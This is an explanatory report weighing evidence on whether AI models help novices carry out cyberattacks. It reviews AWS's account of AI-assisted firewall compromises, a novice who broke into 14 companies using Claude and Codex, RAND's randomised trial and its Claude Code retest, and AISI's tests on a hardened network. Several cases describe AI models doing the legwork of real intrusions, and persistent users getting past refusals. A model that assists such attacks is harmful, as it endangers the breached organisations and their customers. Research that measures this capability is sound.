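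AWS rated the attacker's own ability "low-to-medium". Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) shortened this to "low-skilled". The evidence is better than in most of Anthropic's cases because the attacker left attack plans, source code and victims' details on a server that anyone could read. This let AWS compare what the AI had proposed with the attacker's notes on what went wrong.

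The attacker got in through devices that had weak passwords, no second login check and a control page open to the internet. They then used AI-written programs and free hacking tools to explore the networks behind the firewalls. In the takeovers that AWS confirmed, they stole complete databases of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware, though AWS didn't report any ransomware attacks.

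Almost everything harder than this failed. The attacker's notes record flaws that victims had already fixed and services that were not reachable. The attacker got technically accurate commands from the AI but couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attack had failed. When a target was well defended, they moved on to an easier one.

AWS concluded that the attacker's advantage lay in efficiency and scale, "not in deeper technical skill". By that account, AI saved the attacker labour. But AWS also wrote that the operation would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, and the attacker ended up with custom software that they probably couldn't have written themselves. It is again unclear how much the attacker could have done without AI. People were guessing weak passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed, so AI may have added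 less to the 600 break-ins than to what the attacker did afterwards.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported a case from June 2026 in which a beginner broke into 14 companies while Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the legwork. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, also described the attacker as an amateur.

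Anthropic's 2025 reports had no case like this one, of a novice directing Claude through a series of break-ins. Vague prompts alone are weak evidence that someone lacks skill, but Fadilpašić also reported that the attacker left "a few gaping holes" in their own work, which an expert would be less likely to do. As with the firewalls, how much AI added depends on how well the victims were defended. A beginner with ready-made tools might have broken into some of the 14 companies without AI.

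An attacker who can only beat weak defences can still do a lot of damage. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, argues that there have long been more easy targets than attackers to exploit them. His example is the 2016 breach of Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 that worked. They had time to use only Uber's and one other set before their arrest.

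The Uber criminals could pay for skill, but they ran out of time. If there are many more like them, AI could greatly increase the number of victims just by saving labour, even if novices never learn to break into a well-defended network.

### How all of these findings can be true

Suppose 10,000 novices try to use AI for hacking and 100 of them break in somewhere. Researchers who read criminal forums will mostly come across the other 9,900 and correctly report that beginners get little out of AI. Anthropic, which looks for the most harmful accounts on its own service, will catch some of the 100 and correctly report that people with little skill are carrying out attacks.

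Verizon might receive reports of all 100 break-ins, but they would make up less than half of one per cent of 22,000 breaches, and the victims would rarely know whether the attacker had used AI. Amazon would learn most about an attacker who carelessly left their files on an open server, and careless attackers are more likely to be beginners.

The findings also cover different periods. Verizon's data on breaches ends in October 2025, Anthropic's data on banned accounts in March 2026, and the forum threads in July 2026. Claude improved over these periods, so a novice who gave up in 2024 may have had very different help from one who broke into a company in 2026.

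The real numbers could be far from 100 in 10,000. Anthropic doesn't see people who use other companies' models, and the forum researchers don't see people who never post. None of these sources can show how many of the 100 would have broken in without AI.

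## Controlled tests of novices and of AI agents

A randomised trial can measure how well people perform without AI, a baseline that case reports and forum posts lack. Researchers randomly choose half of the participants to get AI, so the two halves should be about equally skilled and motivated.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research organisation. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and some with technical experience. The AI group used chatbots running Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest were leading models in August 2025, the month Anthropic made its firmest claim about unskilled attackers.

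Participants had eight hours to attempt three simulated attacks, which involved moving through networks, exploiting operating systems and finding software flaws. The attacks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which players prove they have broken in by finding a hidden piece of text.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The gains in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant.

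AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to carry on.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps people when its safeguards are on. A criminal with months to spare could look for a model that refuses less often.

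#### Why an insignificant result doesn't mean no effect

A difference is statistically insignificant if chance could plausibly have produced it, and in a small trial chance can produce large differences. Suppose 19 of 40 novices with AI finish an attack, compared with 12 of 40 without it. The completion rate is 17.5 points higher with AI (47.5% versus 30%), which is close to the gain RAND saw. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a 4-point decrease to a 39-point increase, so AI might have had no effect or might have more than doubled the completion rate.

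Researchers would need nearly 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size. RAND had 157 participants in total, not all of them novices.

The results on the harder attacks are more informative. Hardly anyone finished one even with AI, so AI can't have raised the completion rate by much. If a 2025 chatbot could have guided a typical beginner through one of these attacks in eight hours, many of RAND's participants would have finished.

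The speed figures are harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figure of 2.2 would understate how much time AI saved the others.

### Other tests from 2025

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a clearer effect by counting the steps people completed rather than the attacks they finished. Che and colleagues designed eight tasks that a script kiddie, an attacker who relies on programs other people wrote, might realistically try, and tested 10 mid-2025 models on them. Most of the models wrote working code, and they rarely refused.

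The researchers then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks, either with AI-written code or with only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a second analysis, which compared results task by task, the difference was not significant. A random person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming a random person without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% means no difference.

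Weaker participants gained most, closing an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of that gain could be chance, since people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next anyway. The result is also compatible with RAND's finding that AI helped novices start but rarely finish, because someone who reaches the fourth step of a ten-step attack instead of the third has still failed.

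Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, compared many more people but didn't assign AI at random. In a 72-hour contest in November 2025, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams worked without them. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others. The table compares AI teams with human-only teams of similar rank.

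| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams | Speed of AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times as high | 1.4 times as fast |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times as high | 2.9 times as fast |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times as high | 4.1 times as fast |

AI teams' speed advantage over human teams was largest among experienced teams, while their advantage in challenges solved was largest when weaker teams were included. Reports conflict on how fast the weaker AI teams were. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than similar human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the AI teams were marginally slower on average, whereas the company's own report said they were 43% faster.

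The teams chose whether to use AI, and the ones that did may have been better to begin with. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest used agents, although only 54 teams in the whole event had registered any. The company also has a commercial interest in its advice that employers should train staff to work with AI. Its "early career" group consists of everyone who entered a hacking contest, and people who do that usually know something about hacking.

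### RAND's retest with Claude Code

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, instead of to human participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

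In the earlier trial, which gives a rough baseline for this result, people without AI almost never finished the harder challenges. If ordinary novices could do what the researchers did, the completion rate would rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%, a difference too large to be likely by chance. But the volunteers in that trial worked alone, and a criminal who can buy a ready-made tool would have a higher baseline.

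It is also unclear whether ordinary novices could do the same. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts themselves rather than recruiting new novices and giving half of them Claude Code. Someone who deliberately writes a naive prompt can still tell when a program has frozen and when an attack has worked. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people would find installing Claude Code daunting, but expect chatbots to help. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target.

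No randomised trial of novices with agentic hacking tools appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest thing is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study of one undergraduate who had never tried hacking. She used an agentic tool on challenges from an Austrian contest, and the researchers compared her results with a survey of 29 people who had attempted the contest. They concluded that the tool made it easier to start by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. But she was one of the two researchers and had about six years of experience running computer systems, so her progress is a poor guide to what a complete beginner could do.

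### Better models or better tools?

RAND made three changes between the trial and the retest: it removed the participants, used newer models, and ran those models through an agentic tool instead of a chat window.

A novice using a chatbot has to enter each suggested command, notice when it fails, describe the failure and work out what to ask next. Good advice is wasted if the novice gets any of this wrong. Claude Code runs the command itself, reads the error message and tries something else, so the user needs much less skill. RAND tested only two of the four possible combinations:

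| | Chat | Agentic tool |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 models** | Almost nobody finished the harder attacks | Not tested |
| **2026 models** | Not tested | Claude Code finished every attack |

RAND's results therefore can't show how much each change contributed, but other tests suggest that both matter. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, asked 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory, as Claude Code does, then closed the gap between Mythos and other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* calls the model "only part of the equation".

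Using a better model can also determine whether an attack succeeds. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

Agents also make it easy to use more computing power on an attack, because they can keep working for hours, while a chatbot waits for the user after every answer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of them 32 steps long. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of a plateau.

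*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) directly compared coding agents with chatbots in ordinary programming. In the experiment, 59 computer science students wrote a program with one or the other, then extended it. Agents made the students more productive and hid differences in their background skill, but the students who used them understood their code less well and found it harder to extend. Agent users sent about half as many prompts as chatbot users in the first task (5.8 against 11.6), but more in the second (6.8 against 4.7). A novice hacker with an agent might similarly do well until something needs changing.

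The difference between chat and agents helps explain why the evidence from 2025 seemed contradictory. RAND's novices had chatbots and mostly failed, while the extortionist in Anthropic's August report had Claude Code and stole data from several organisations. But the extortionist was also skilled, and beginners on criminal forums were still complaining about AI coding tools in 2026, so this difference isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic found that banned users' choice of platform was unrelated to how risky their actions were, but its examples were Claude Code and the API, and people can build agents with either.

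### Targets that don't fight back

The systems in RAND's challenges were vulnerable, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them, as a company's security team would. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, and that tests of attack alone don't measure this.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders. The defending agents successfully patched 54.3% of the time, and the attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared once they had to work under operational constraints. Patching and breaking in are different tasks, so these rates don't show how often a defender would stop an attacker. They are still a reason not to assume that AI helps only attackers.

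Zero Energy was a harder target than RAND's and ran automated protection software, but like RAND's it had no security staff. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 per run, so an attack like this is cheap for anyone who can get an equally capable model to cooperate. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

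### Was the 2025 claim true when Anthropic made it?

Anthropic claimed in August 2025 that people with few technical skills had already used AI for complex operations. The RAND trial can't refute this, because it measured typical results and Anthropic was writing about particular people. If one novice in a thousand could carry out a complex attack with AI, a trial with 157 participants would probably not include such a person. The trial also didn't give participants Claude Code or ask them to write ransomware, which the seller in the August report had done.

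But Anthropic wrote in its announcement that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime, which is a claim about attackers in general. Anthropic had published no controlled evidence for this claim, and RAND's trial of models from that period didn't clearly support it.

Claude's results in hacking contests from the same year also suggest that it struggled with difficult attacks. At a contest that Airbnb held for technology companies in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams, according to Anthropic. In April it had solved nothing in the qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests. A novice using Claude in 2025 could have got quick help with easier problems, but not with the hardest ones.

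The claim has become truer since then. By April 2026, Claude Code could carry out attacks that RAND's participants almost never finished, with very little help from its user. Sperisen and colleagues inferred that novices would be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". To test that directly, researchers would need to give Claude Code to a random half of a large group of novices and have a security team defend the network.
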